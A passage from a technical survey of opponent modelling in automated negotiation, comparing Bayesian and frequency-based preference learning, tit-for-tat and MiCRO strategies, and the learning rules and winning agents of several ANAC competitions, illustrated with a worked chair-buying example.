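| Bayesian, without domain knowledge | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian, with domain knowledge | 0.83 | 0.76 |

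Domain knowledge made no difference to the agreement. One likely reason is that the opening bid already shows which end of each range the opponent prefers. When every score rises or falls steadily across its range, a domain model can add little to that.

The largest test was the ten-issue negotiation between the police union and the city, where the learning agents used the separate version of the algorithm. The learning agents no longer stayed clearly closer to the frontier than Trade-Off, but they still reached agreements with a higher utility. The learning agent without domain knowledge made some large unfortunate moves, as did Trade-Off. Starting knowledge seems to have mattered more here than in the service contract, as one would expect if the algorithm had to estimate twenty things at once from a few dozen bids. But each comparison used only one kind of opponent, and a fairly cooperative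 one.

### Counting values and changes

A simpler method, counting how often each option appeared in the opponent's bids, spread through the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between bargaining programs that began in 2010. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* explains that programs in the 2011 contest knew neither the opponent's strategy nor its preferences in advance. Some entrants used counting, and others used versions of the Bayesian algorithm.

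The best-known of these frequency models comes from a program called HardHeaded. Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, describe how it works. The score of a value is the number of times the opponent has offered it, divided by the count for the most frequent value on that issue. If the opponent's bids have included a Dell laptop 20 times, an HP 10 times and a Mac 15 times, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.75. The weights start out equal. Whenever an issue keeps the same value from one bid to the next, its weight goes up, and the model then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

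wᵢ ← (wᵢ + ε · sᵢ) / Σⱼ (wⱼ + ε · sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if issue i has not changed and 0 if it has, and ε is a small constant.

Suppose the price-first supplier bids high-slow-black, then high-fast-black, then high-slow-silver, and ε is 0.1.

| After | Price weight | Delivery weight | Colour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bid | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second bid (delivery changed) | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
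| Third bid (delivery and colour changed) | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The model has identified the most important issue, but not how much it outweighs the others. It scores slow delivery 1 and fast delivery 0.5, and it scores black 1 and silver 0.5 for colour. It scores the middle price 0, the same as the low price, because the supplier has offered neither.

Some competitors changed the details. The Smith program, for example, based each issue's weight on how often the opponent had offered that issue's most frequent value. For these three bids, the shares are 3/3 for price and 2/3 for each of the other two issues, which gives weights of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29 after rescaling.

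Tunalı and colleagues cite comparisons by Baarslag in which frequency models usually did better than Bayesian ones in practice. They say this is likely because a frequency model has no list of profiles, assumes no rate of concession, and takes very little time to update, which leaves more time for exploring possible deals.

### When the opponent does not behave as assumed

The frequency model still depends on how the opponent bids. *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, lists the assumptions behind the competitors' models. Bayesian models assume that the opponent's concessions follow a particular function of time. Frequency models assume that opponents offer the values they prefer more often, and that the number of times an issue's value changes indicates the issue's importance. Some models also assume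 that the first bid is the opponent's favourite deal. Many programs do open with their favourite deal, but IAMcrazyHaggler picked its first bid at random.

Stubborn opponents can badly mislead the Bayesian learner. If the price-first supplier makes its second bid, high-fast-black, and then keeps repeating it, the bid stays worth 0.8 to the supplier, but the buyer expects the supplier's utility to keep falling by 0.05 a round.

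| Number of high-fast-black bids so far | Utility expected of the latest | Probability of price-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.60 | above 0.999 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The buyer grows more certain over the first seven of these bids, even though the repetitions contain no new information about the supplier's priorities. After the eighth, the bid is worth more to a price-first supplier than the buyer expects at this stage of the talks, and a delivery-first supplier, to whom it is worth only 0.4, begins to fit better. By the sixteenth, the buyer is almost sure, wrongly, that the supplier is delivery-first. A larger spread would slow this down, but it would also slow the learning. The opposite mistake can happen as early as the second bid, if a delivery-first supplier in a hurry gives way on delivery. The buyer would then put the probability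 that the supplier is price-first at 0.97.

Repeated bids harm a frequency model in a different way. When a bid is repeated, no issue changes, so every weight gets the same increase, and rescaling pulls the weights together. Tunalı and colleagues found in experiments that the weights converge on 1/n, where n is the number of issues. If the supplier in the counting example repeats its third bid, high-slow-silver, ten more times, the weights go from 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33 to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The repetition also distorts the scores. Silver now has a count of 11 and black 2, so black's score falls to 0.18 and the model wrongly ranks silver as the supplier's favourite. Programs often repeat bids for long periods, partly to avoid revealing their preferences.

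Random choice is less simple. Some programs set themselves a target and propose any deal worth at least that much, so that one bid need not be a concession from the last. The chair domain shows when such bids are still informative. If the price-first supplier picks at random from all the deals above its target, these are the chances that an issue keeps its value from one bid to the next:

| Supplier's target | Price unchanged | Delivery unchanged | Colour unchanged |
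|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 52% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 41% | 53% | 53% |

While its target is high, the supplier cannot change the price and still meet the target, so the model correctly ranks price first. Once the target has dropped to 0.4, the supplier can reach it at any of the three prices, and price changes more often than the other issues. Price also has three possible values while the other issues have two, so it is more likely to change by chance alone. Tunalı and colleagues describe the same reversal in competition programs, which keep the important issues fixed in early bids but may later concede on an important issue and make up for it on several minor ones.

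A supplier who bids completely at random gives neither method anything to learn, but the Bayesian learner may still draw strong conclusions. A second bid of low-slow-black would put the probability of delivery-first at 0.97, and a third of high-fast-black would bring it back to 0.62. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest checking how the probabilities are spread over the whole list of profiles. If no group of profiles stands out after many bids, the agent is not learning and could switch to a Boulware tactic, holding out until the erratic opponent happens to propose something acceptable. This check does not protect against the stubborn supplier, who makes the buyer very sure of the wrong profile, or against an opponent who chooses its concessions to deceive.

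### Comparing the estimate with the true profile

Researchers have often judged a learning method by the deals it leads to. Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Towards a Quality Assessment Method for Learning Preference Profiles in Negotiation*, call this an indirect assessment. Tunalı and colleagues point out that a deal also depends on how the agent bids, when it accepts and how it uses its estimate. In the previous section's car sale, for example, the Bayesian learner's bids suited its opponents much better than ABMP's did, yet the two earned about the same. In a simulation the researcher knows the opponent's true profile and can compare the estimate with it directly.

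One common measure is the Pearson correlation between the true utilities U and the estimated utilities U′ of all the deals in the domain:

r = Σ (U(b) − Ū) · (U′(b) − Ū′) / √(Σ (U(b) − Ū)² · Σ (U′(b) − Ū′)²)

The sums run over every deal b, and Ū and Ū′ are the averages. A correlation of 1 means the estimate is exact up to a change of scale, which does not affect which deals the opponent prefers. In the counting example, the estimate's correlation with the price-first supplier's true utilities is 0.89 after three bids and 0.48 after the ten repetitions.

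A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer has learned much from the bids. A buyer who knows how the supplier ranks the values on each of the three issues, and assumes equal weights, would get a correlation of 0.87 before seeing any bids. A buyer who mistook the price-first supplier for the delivery-first one would still get 0.65, although that mistake leads to the wrong trade-off. Most of the correlation comes from knowing which values the opponent prefers on each issue, and in a predictable domain the buyer already knows this.

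Other measures therefore assess parts of the estimate. Spearman's rank correlation compares the estimated order of the issue weights with the true order. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and with three issues it is 0.5 if the estimate swaps the top two. For the scores, a researcher can square the error for each value and give more weight to the values the opponent likes best. A researcher can also compare the areas under the estimated and true Pareto frontiers, on the view that a negotiator mainly needs to know where the good deals are, or count the pairs of deals that the estimate puts in the wrong order.

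### Comparing periods instead of single bids

Tunalı and colleagues used several of these measures to test a corrected frequency model. The model divides the opponent's bids into successive periods of equal length and compares how often each value appeared in the last two. For each issue, it uses a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance, to determine whether the opponent's bidding has changed. It raises the weights of the unchanged issues only if the opponent seems to have conceded on some other issue, so a long run of identical bids does not change the weights.

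The increase shrinks over time as 10 · (1 − t⁵), where t runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the deadline. It is 9.7 halfway through and 4.1 with a tenth of the time left. This limits the error when the opponent concedes late on what matters most to it. To keep repeated bids from distorting the scores, the model adds 1 to every count and raises the ratio of counts to the power 0.25. After the supplier's ten repetitions of high-slow-silver, black would score 0.71 instead of 0.18, which is still below silver.

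Tunalı and colleagues ran 3,200 negotiations in eight domains, against five opponents that bid in quite different ways. Both models ran inside the same program and used HardHeaded's bidding strategy, so only the learning differed. The table gives the average correlations, with the classic model first and the repaired one second.

| Opponent | How it bids | Utilities of all deals | Order of issue weights |
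|---|---|---|---|
| AgentK | Any deal above its target | 0.83, 0.91 | 0.58, 0.76 |
| IAmHaggler2011 | Deals in a narrow range, often repeated | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.32, 0.78 |
| TheNegotiatorReloaded | Deals nearest its target, adjusted to the opponent | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.63 |
| Boulware | Deals nearest its target, conceding late | 0.78, 0.91 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| Conceder | Any deal above its target, conceding early | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.38, 0.67 |

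The classic model estimated the utilities of whole deals fairly well but was poor at ranking the issues by importance, which a negotiator needs to do to make trade-offs. Its rankings were least accurate against IAmHaggler2011, the program that repeats its bids, and the repair helped most there. Tunalı and colleagues had included the Boulware agent as a case that broke none of the classic model's assumptions outright, yet the model ranked the Boulware agent's issues less accurately than AgentK's. AgentK's varied bids may have revealed more about its preferences while its demands were still high.

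The results also varied by domain. For the order of the weights, the classic model's correlation ranged from 0.21 in a travel domain to 0.59 in two others, while the repaired model's ranged from 0.35 to 0.96. The repair helped least in the medium-sized England–Zimbabwe domain, where it raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.35. The classic model was slightly better at estimating whole deals in the laptop domain, where the two sides had little to disagree about. Tunalı and colleagues had not tuned their settings exhaustively, so a frequency model might do better than these results. They did not test the Bayesian algorithm alongside the frequency models.

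## How knowledge of the opponent changes the choice of tactics, 2009 to 2024

An estimate of the supplier's preferences is useful only if it changes what the buyer does. Suppose the buyer has bid middle-fast-black, which it values at 0.85, and the supplier has refused, so the buyer needs another bid.

A buyer with no prior knowledge can only work down its own ranking, where the next deal is low-fast-silver. The buyer loses only 0.05 in utility by offering it, but neither kind of supplier gains anything, so it is an unfortunate move. A buyer with partial knowledge, who knows the order in which the supplier ranks the values on each issue, can avoid this mistake, because raising the price and changing nothing else is certain to benefit the supplier. A buyer with complete knowledge also knows how much the supplier would gain. The last two rows of the table assume that this buyer aims for the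 largest Nash product.

| What the buyer knows | Next bid | Buyer's utility | Price-first supplier's utility | Delivery-first supplier's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low-fast-silver | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of values | High-fast-black | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Everything, price-first supplier | High-fast-black | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Everything, delivery-first supplier | Low-slow-black | 0.5 | – | 0.8 |

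Against the price-first supplier, the partly informed buyer makes the same bid as a fully informed one. Against the delivery-first supplier, the partly informed buyer gives up 0.15 and raises the supplier's utility by only 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.4. By conceding on delivery and asking for a low price in return, it could have given up 0.35 and raised the supplier's utility by 0.5.

Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, use the same three levels. They count knowledge as partial if an earlier encounter has left a fairly certain estimate of the opponent's profile, or if the domain is partly predictable. They expect complete knowledge only in some repeated negotiations.

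### Replying in kind

The buyer must also decide how much to concede. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov made this depend on the opponent's behaviour in a strategy they published in 2009. It mirrors the opponent's moves, and relies on the Bayesian estimate of the opponent's profile to recognise them. Each turn has three steps:

1. Classify the opponent's latest move as one of the six kinds, such as a concession or a selfish move.
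2. Match it with a move of the same kind and about the same size.
3. Look for a deal on the estimated Pareto frontier that is worth at least as much to oneself as the matching bid, and propose that instead.

Suppose the buyer has opened with low-fast-black, worth 1.0 to itself, and the supplier has moved from high-slow-black to high-fast-black. By the buyer's estimate, this lowered the supplier's own value by 0.2, so it was a concession. A matching concession would lower the buyer's value to 0.8. The only deal worth exactly 0.8 to the buyer is low-fast-silver, which would give the supplier nothing. The third step replaces it with middle-fast-black, which is worth 0.85 to the buyer and 0.5 to the supplier. If the supplier then goes back to high-slow-black, a selfish move, the buyer goes back to low-fast-black. The supplier therefore cannot keep gaining concessions without making any of its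 own.

The third step also makes the strategy forgiving. Suppose the supplier wrongly believes that the buyer likes silver, and changes its bid from high-fast-black to high-fast-silver. Both sides lose 0.2. If the buyer retaliated strictly, it would move from middle-fast-black to middle-fast-silver, and both would lose another 0.2. But high-fast-black is on the frontier and is worth 0.7 to the buyer, more than the 0.65 of the retaliatory bid, so the buyer proposes it instead. The supplier gets an offer worth 0.8 rather than a punishment for its mistake.

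The buyer conceded from 0.85 to 0.7 in reply to the supplier's blunder, even though the blunder gave it nothing. A supplier who understood the strategy could exploit this generosity by blundering on purpose, since a bidder loses nothing when its bid is refused. If the buyer estimates the supplier's profile poorly, it might also mistake a concession for a selfish move and respond selfishly.

A later program, Nice Tit for Tat, begins by cooperating and then replies in kind, while aiming for the deal with the largest Nash product. Its designers had to decide what replying in kind means when each side has its own utility function. The supplier's move to high-fast-black lowered its own utility by 0.2 and raised the buyer's by 0.5. If the buyer matches the supplier's loss, it bids middle-fast-black, but if it matches its own gain, it has to raise the supplier's utility from 0.2 to at least 0.7,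 which requires bidding high-fast-black. The buyer can observe its own gain directly but has to estimate the supplier's loss. In either case, it needs an estimate of the supplier's utility to choose a reply that the supplier will value.

### What a perfect model would be worth

The buyer in these examples has an accurate model, but real models contain errors. A researcher can measure the most a model could contribute by running a program with the opponent's true profile, running it again with no model, and comparing the results. Results with a learned model should fall somewhere between the two.

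Opponent models can be compared fairly only if the rest of the program stays the same. *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations*, a thesis from Delft, found that the field had no fair method for comparing them, and introduced a way to isolate the components of a negotiation strategy. A researcher can then swap only the model and measure the gain over having no model.

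The chair domain shows how much the gain can vary. Suppose the supplier will accept any deal worth at least 0.7 to it. The buyer demands 1.0 in the first round, 0.85 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 0.5 from then on. Without a model of the supplier's preferences, the buyer offers a random deal that meets its demand each round, while a perfect model lets it offer the one the supplier likes best.

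| Buyer's minimum demand | Deals to choose from | Supplier's utility, random choice | Supplier's utility, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The model doesn't help in the first round, because only one deal is good enough for the buyer. In the third round the buyer uses it to pick high-fast-black, and the supplier accepts. A buyer without a model has one chance in four of picking that deal in the third round and one in seven in each later round. If the talks end after four rounds, this buyer reaches a deal 36 percent of the time and earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.70 for the buyer with the perfect model. If the talks go on for 23 rounds, the same buyer reaches a deal 97 percent of the time and earns 0.68. The perfect model's advantage shrinks from 0.45 to 0.02 because a buyer with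 many bids and few deals to try will come across the right one by chance.

As in Jonker and colleagues' car sales, learning the opponent's preferences also helps less when the two sides have the same priorities. If the buyer put price first too, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the two sides' utilities for any black deal would add up to 1.2. Every black deal worth 0.7 to the buyer would be worth 0.5 to the supplier, so the buyer could not make the supplier better off by choosing one of these deals over another. The buyer would benefit only from learning that the supplier also wants black.

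Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues compared the opponent models used by competition programs to determine when they help in real-time negotiation. They found that a model's performance depends on the negotiation setting. When the deadline was measured in seconds, a slow model could even leave a program worse off than having no model.

### Choosing a whole strategy

All these programs use their information to choose the next bid. A program can also use such information to choose between complete strategies, for instance a stubborn one for an opponent in a hurry and a more flexible one for an opponent who will not move first. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai, 2021) describes an earlier "meta-agent" that chooses before the session starts. It predicts from the features of the domain how well each negotiator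 in a portfolio would do, and uses the one with the best forecast for the whole session. It cannot switch to another negotiator if the opponent turns out to be unusual.

A program must recognise how its opponent bids before it can choose tactics to suit the opponent as well as the domain. Li and colleagues trained an agent to do this using ten opponent strategies: two basic ones, random and Boulware, and eight that had reached competition finals. The agent always used Nice Tit for Tat, since a soft strategy would end the talks too soon and a very tough one might drive the opponent away. It recorded simulated sessions against known strategies, and a neural network learned from these records to tell the strategies apart.

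The network receives utilities rather than bids, so that what it learns in one domain can apply in another. Each round, the agent calculates the utility of its own bid and the opponent's bid under both sides' utility functions, true and estimated. It records how these values have changed since the last round and which of the six kinds of move the opponent has made, ignoring changes of 0.002 or less. An agent with complete knowledge gets 22 figures per round, while one with partial or no knowledge gets 18 because it lacks the opponent's true utilities. An agent without complete knowledge also classifies the opponent's moves using an estimated preference profile, so errors in that profile can lead it to misjudge how the opponent negotiates.

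Li and colleagues measured how often the agent recognised its opponent's strategy at different points in the session. They conclude that recognition is feasible in this simplified setting, where every opponent comes from the pool and keeps to one strategy throughout. Their results do not show how much an agent would earn by acting on what it recognised.

Sengupta and colleagues built a program that uses its knowledge of the opponent to choose a strategy, and can switch strategies in the middle of a session. For each negotiator in a base set, the program learns a strategy for bargaining against it by trial and error. The reward is the utility of the final deal, or −1 if there is none. During a session, a classifier estimates from the opponent's recent offers the probability that it is behaving like each of the base negotiators. The program then selects the matching strategy or combines several.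 For example, if the opponent looks 70 percent like a stubborn negotiator and 30 percent like a soft one, and the strategies for these two would demand utilities of 0.8 and 0.9, a weighted average would demand 0.83. Between sessions, a separate component determines whether to add new strategies or replace old ones.

This program does not estimate the opponent's preferences. The classifier uses only each offer's value to the program, and the strategies set only how much to demand. The simplest version then bids the deal whose value to the program is closest to that demand. A chair buyer who wanted 0.5 would find two such deals, low-slow-black and high-fast-silver, and have no reason to prefer either, although they are worth 0.4 and 0.6 to the price-first supplier. A program that recognises the opponent's strategy could therefore still gain from modelling the opponent's preferences.

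### When each side knows the other's ranking, or only its own

*Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) compares the two extremes of knowledge under the same rules. Each party has only a ranking of the possible deals from best to worst, which people find easier to give than utilities. The parties take turns making offers and may not repeat an offer either has already made. If they have refused every deal but one, they accept it, because both prefer any agreement to none.

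The rules limit how many deals each side can refuse. Suppose the buyer and the price-first supplier have agreed on black chairs, which leaves six deals, and the buyer makes the first offer. The buyer can refuse two offers and the supplier three before only one deal remains. The buyer can therefore avoid its two worst deals (middle-slow and high-slow), and the supplier can avoid its three worst (low-fast, low-slow and middle-fast). Hazon and colleagues prove that rational parties, whatever they know about each other, never agree on a deal that either side could have avoided this way, so only high-fast is left.

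Knowing the opponent's preferences matters when more than one deal survives. In two of the paper's examples, the first party ranks six deals from A, the best, to F, the worst. One opponent ranks them F, D, E, A, C, B. The other has the same ranking, except that it prefers A to E. The table shows what the first party gets from each of two opening offers if both sides then play as well as they can.

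| First party's opening offer | Opponent prefers E to A | Opponent prefers A to E |
|---|---|---|
| B, the opponent's worst deal | D | D |
| E, the first party's second-worst deal | E | A |

Offering E, its fifth choice, wins the first party its favourite deal, A, against the second opponent. The opponent refuses E because it knows it can get A. This uses up one of the opponent's three refusals and saves the first party from having to refuse E later. The first party can then refuse D and F, the opponent can refuse B and C, and A is left. The first opponent would accept E at once, because it prefers E to what would follow. A party that knows everything except how the opponent ranks these two deals has to choose between settling for its fourth choice and risking its fifth for a chance at its first.

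With full information, each side can work out such moves. Under Hazon and colleagues' rule, the party making an offer proposes a deal that is avoidable for both sides, if one exists, and otherwise the deal its opponent likes least. The other party accepts if the offer is at least as good as what it would get by refusing and continuing under the same rule. These strategies form an equilibrium at every stage of the talks, meaning that neither side can gain by departing from them alone. A program can find them in time proportional to the number of deals, whereas the previous method took time proportional to the square of that number.

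With no information, neither side knows the other's ranking or has any probabilities for it. Hazon and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies is an equilibrium under every possible set of rankings. They instead propose a maximin strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In the example, the first party never offers E or F, and refuses both. This guarantees the party at least D, but rules out the offer of E that could have won A. If both sides play maximin strategies, neither can improve its guarantee by switching.

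The trial with 150 people tested only the full-information case. Participants negotiated either with each other or with a program that played the equilibrium strategy, using ten sets of rankings that differed in how far the two sides disagreed. People tended to reach the equilibrium deal even though they often departed from the equilibrium strategy. The program did significantly better than people.

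This was unexpected, because Kraus, one of the co-authors, had found in earlier work that a program playing the equilibrium did very badly with people, even though it too had full information. Hazon and colleagues know of few cases where such programs do well. One is a three-player market, where the designers attributed the program's success to competition between the players. The rules may help explain the new result. A person who finds an offer insulting can refuse it but cannot prevent a deal, because one of the remaining deals will go through anyway, whereas a house seller can walk away.

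Under what economists call the rational compromise rule, both sides go down their own rankings one step at a time and stop when a deal appears on both lists. The equilibrium deal is always among those the rule selects. In the chair example, after two steps the buyer has listed low-fast and middle-fast, and the supplier has listed high-slow and high-fast. The third step adds high-fast to the buyer's list, and that is the agreement. Each side needs only its own ranking to take these steps, which suggests that a negotiator might do well without a model of the other side.

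### The case for not modelling the opponent

In 2022 De Jonge presented a strategy that works in much this way. He called it MiCRO, for "minimal concession in reply to new offers". *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) sets out the two-party version before extending it to more parties. MiCRO first sorts all the deals in the domain by their value to itself. During the session it counts m, the number of different offers it has made, and n, the number of different offers it has received. On each turn it follows three rules:

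1. If m is no larger than n, the next bid is the best deal it has not yet proposed. If m is larger than n, the next bid is one of its earlier bids, chosen at random.
2. It accepts the opponent's latest offer if that is worth at least as much to it as the worst deal it is now willing to propose.
3. Otherwise, it makes the bid.

Suppose both the buyer and the price-first supplier use MiCRO to choose among the six black deals. The buyer bids low-fast and the supplier bids high-slow. The buyer then moves one step down to middle-fast, and the supplier moves one step down to high-fast. The buyer accepts because its own next bid would have been high-fast. After four offers, they have reached the deal with the largest Nash product, and neither has estimated anything about the other.

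With silver chairs included, MiCRO makes the same bad bid as the uninformed buyer at the start of this section, low-fast-silver. The supplier refuses, and both continue down their lists. They still agree on high-fast-black, after six or seven offers depending on how the supplier breaks a tie, so the bad bid only delays the agreement slightly.

MiCRO is hard to exploit because each of its concessions requires a new offer from the opponent. If the supplier keeps repeating high-slow-black, the buyer concedes no further than its second-best deal and repeats its first two bids until the deadline. Fatima and colleagues' buyer would have given way at its own deadline. The Bayesian learner would have kept drawing conclusions from the repeated offers, which MiCRO ignores.

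De Jonge proved that MiCRO is game-theoretically optimal, but only in certain types of domain and under mild assumptions about the opponent. Cases where these conditions fail are easy to construct, because MiCRO measures a concession by steps on its list, regardless of how much utility it gives up at each step. The chair, for example, is worth €100 to the buyer and €60 to the supplier. If the price can be any whole number of euros from 60 to 100, two MiCRO agents agree on €80. If the only prices allowed are the whole euros from 60 to 70, and then 80, 90 and 100, the supplier's first three steps cost it €10 each, while the buyer's cost €1 each. They then agree on €67, which gives the buyer a profit of €33 and the supplier €7.

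The opponent's behaviour also matters. A supplier who knows the buyer's exact ranking can make offers that it does not want accepted. Among the twelve deals, it could open with low-fast-silver, worth 0.8 to the buyer, when the buyer will accept nothing below 0.85. It could follow with high-fast-black, worth 0.7, when the buyer's limit is 0.8, and continue just below the limit. After nine such offers, the buyer would propose high-slow-black, worth 0.2 to the buyer and 1.0 to the supplier. This tactic requires nearly complete knowledge, and a supplier who simply works down its own list cannot use it. If the supplier is wrong about the buyer's limit and the first offer meets it, the buyer accepts a deal worth nothing to the supplier.

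MiCRO also needs time to work down its ranking of deals. The negotiation between the police union and the city has 7,128,000 possible deals, so thirty bids would cover only the top 0.0004 percent. A fast program can make more bids, but a person using MiCRO would probably reach the deadline without a deal. In a large domain with a short deadline, a negotiator has to skip most of its ranking, and some idea of the other side's priorities helps it choose which deals to propose.

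Even where MiCRO is safe, it may earn less than it could, because it makes the same small concessions to a supplier who is about to give in as to one who will not. A buyer who recognised that the supplier was about to give in could stand firm on middle-fast-black and keep 0.85 instead of 0.7. Baarslag and colleagues compare negotiation to poker, where a player can earn more by exploiting a weak opponent than by playing optimally. In a tournament with many weak programs, a strategy that exploits them may therefore finish ahead of MiCRO. De Jonge argued that the standard competition domains were too simple to test opponent models, so he did not conclude from MiCRO's success there that such models are useless.

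## Competitions with repeated encounters, 2013 to 2025

In the first three years of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, the organisers started every session afresh, so no program could carry over information about its opponents. From 2013 they experimented with letting programs keep records. They also varied whether a program could identify an opponent it had faced before, and whether that opponent still had the same preferences. These choices largely determined what a program could learn from earlier sessions.

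### What the rules let agents carry over

Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, describes how the rules changed. In 2013 agents could store information between sessions, but the organisers hid the opponents' names. An agent could therefore learn how opponents tend to behave, but could not adapt to any one of them. An agent buying chairs, for example, might learn that suppliers usually cut prices at the last minute, without knowing whether it had met the current supplier before. The Fawkes, a program from Delft University of Technology, won in 2013, according to *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition ANAC 2015*. In 2014 the organisers removed the storage option and switched to domains with around 10³⁰ possible deals.

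In 2017 and 2018, agents could again keep information between sessions, but in a different form. Three agents negotiated at a time, and all three had to accept a deal. The same agents met five times in the same domain with the same profiles. Under the published rules (ANAC, 2017), each agent received the names of its past opponents and its own utility for every offer exchanged. An agent could not keep the full list of past bids, but it could model its opponents' preferences during a session and save the model.

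In 2021 the organisers returned to two-party sessions and tried to let agents learn more freely. Every pair of agents negotiated in the same fixed set of scenarios, so an agent with free access to its records could have learned about a scenario while facing one opponent and used that knowledge against the next. To prevent this, the organisers separated negotiating from learning with an elaborate system of data files. The system discouraged entrants. Only eight teams took part, and only two of their agents learned anything between sessions.

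The 2022 league had simpler rules. Each agent received its opponent's name, could save any data in a folder, and met every opponent 50 times, each time in a new, randomly generated scenario. ANL (2023), the rulebook for the following year, repeated this challenge and specified that no agent would face the same opponent twice with the same profile.

### How the 2017 and 2018 winners used past sessions

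The 2017 winner, PonPokoAgent, did not use its history. *ANAC 2017* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021) reports that it earned 0.75 on average, more than any other finalist. At the start of each session it picked one of five concession patterns at random. In one, its minimum demand fell steadily from 1 to 0.78. In another, it stayed at 0.9 or above until the last one percent of the session and then dropped to about 0.7. The designer wanted the random choice to stop opponents from predicting the program's behaviour from earlier sessions.

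The programs that did use their history mostly recorded how much they had managed to get:

- CaduceusDC16, which came second, let a panel of successful programs from earlier years vote on each move. It also kept a threshold below which it rejected any offer, whatever the panel advised. After a deal worth 0.8, it would raise a threshold of 0.6 to 0.8.
- Rubick, in third place, would not go below the highest utility any opponent had ever offered it. It also kept a list of past bids that one of its two opponents had accepted, and used them when time was almost up.
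- ParsAgent3, third in a separate ranking by the product of all three utilities, looked at the range of offers it had received from each opponent in the previous session. If the best and worst differed by less than 0.3, it classed the opponent as hard-headed and refused to concede this time.

Of these records, only Rubick's list contains much information about an opponent's preferences. An agent in this competition could have learned a good deal more, because its opponents' weights and scores stayed the same for all five sessions.

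AgentHerb did so in 2018. It recorded which bids each opponent had accepted or rejected, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether that opponent would accept a new one. In standard notation,

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

where each x describes a feature of the bid and each b measures how much that feature matters. A chair buyer's model of the price-first supplier might have a = −2, with 3 added for a high price and 1 for slow delivery. It would then give high-fast-black a 73 percent chance of acceptance and low-slow-black 27 percent. AgentHerb weighed these chances against its own utility when choosing its bids. Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues (2019), in *ANAC 2018*, report that it had the highest social welfare, meaning the sum of all the parties' utilities, with an average of 1.89 for the three.

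The 2018 winner for individual utility, AgreeableAgent2018, estimated preferences by counting values during the current session. Beta One, in third place, used its history to adjust how selfishly it bid. When the organisers later ran a tournament with only the top three, Meng wan, originally second, earned the most and AgreeableAgent2018 earned the least, so a program's rank evidently depended heavily on its opponents.

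### When profiles change, only the strategy carries over

A program like AgentHerb would have gained little from its records in 2022. An agent can learn an opponent's preferences over several sessions when profiles are fixed, but that year the software drew new weights for every session, with every possible division of the total weight equally likely. A supplier that put price first in one session was therefore no more likely than any other to do so in the next.

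The software also drew the scores for each value at random, so an agent could not infer preferences from the domain either. All the issues were categorical, like the colour of the chairs, and none was predictable in the sense used in the earlier sections. An agent could not have used a label such as "low price" to infer which party wanted it. It could infer preferences only from the bids of the current session, which lasted 60 seconds.

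The opponent's program persisted from one scenario to the next, and with it habits such as conceding early or repeating one bid until the last second. But an agent had to record these habits in a form that still made sense in a different scenario. CaduceusDC16's threshold would not have made sense, because a deal worth 0.8 in one scenario might be out of reach in the next. Some random scenarios had much more opposition between the two sides than others. When Renting divided the 2022 scenarios into three groups by their degree of opposition, the agents scored 0.81 on average in the group with the least and 0.47 in the group with the most. The time at which an opponent starts to concede is easier to reuse across scenarios.

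### What ChargingBoul learns

ChargingBoul, a program from the University of Tulsa, measures that time. In each session it estimates the opponent's preferences from scratch by counting. It keeps only two whole numbers for the next session, which it computes from the sequence of bids it has received.

The unique bid index shows how late the opponent began to make new offers. ChargingBoul splits the opponent's bids into an earlier and a later half and counts the different bids in each. If the later half contains more, it adds 1 to the index and repeats the procedure on that half alone. Suppose a supplier makes 64 bids, of which the first 62 are the same and the last two are new:

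| Bids compared | Different bids in earlier half | Different bids in later half | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Last 32 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Last 16 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Last 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Last 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Last 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 (stop) |

An index of 5 means the supplier began to move in about the last 1/32 of the session. The average utility index works the same way, but compares how much the bids in each half are worth to ChargingBoul.

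At the next meeting, ChargingBoul treats an opponent with a unique bid index of 5 or more as Boulware. Otherwise it treats the opponent as a hardliner if the average utility index is 2 or less, and as a conceder if it is higher. A supplier that makes the same bid every time scores 0 on both indexes and counts as a hardliner. A supplier that improves its offer with every bid counts as a conceder, because each later half is worth more than the one before it.

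Against a Boulware opponent, ChargingBoul tries to concede just as late. Its target utility at time t is

g(t) = m + (1 − m) · (1 − t^(1/E)), where E = 0.2 · 2^(5 − index)

The lowest target, m, is normally 0.5. A smaller E delays the concession:

| Opponent's index last time | Target at 80% of the session | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
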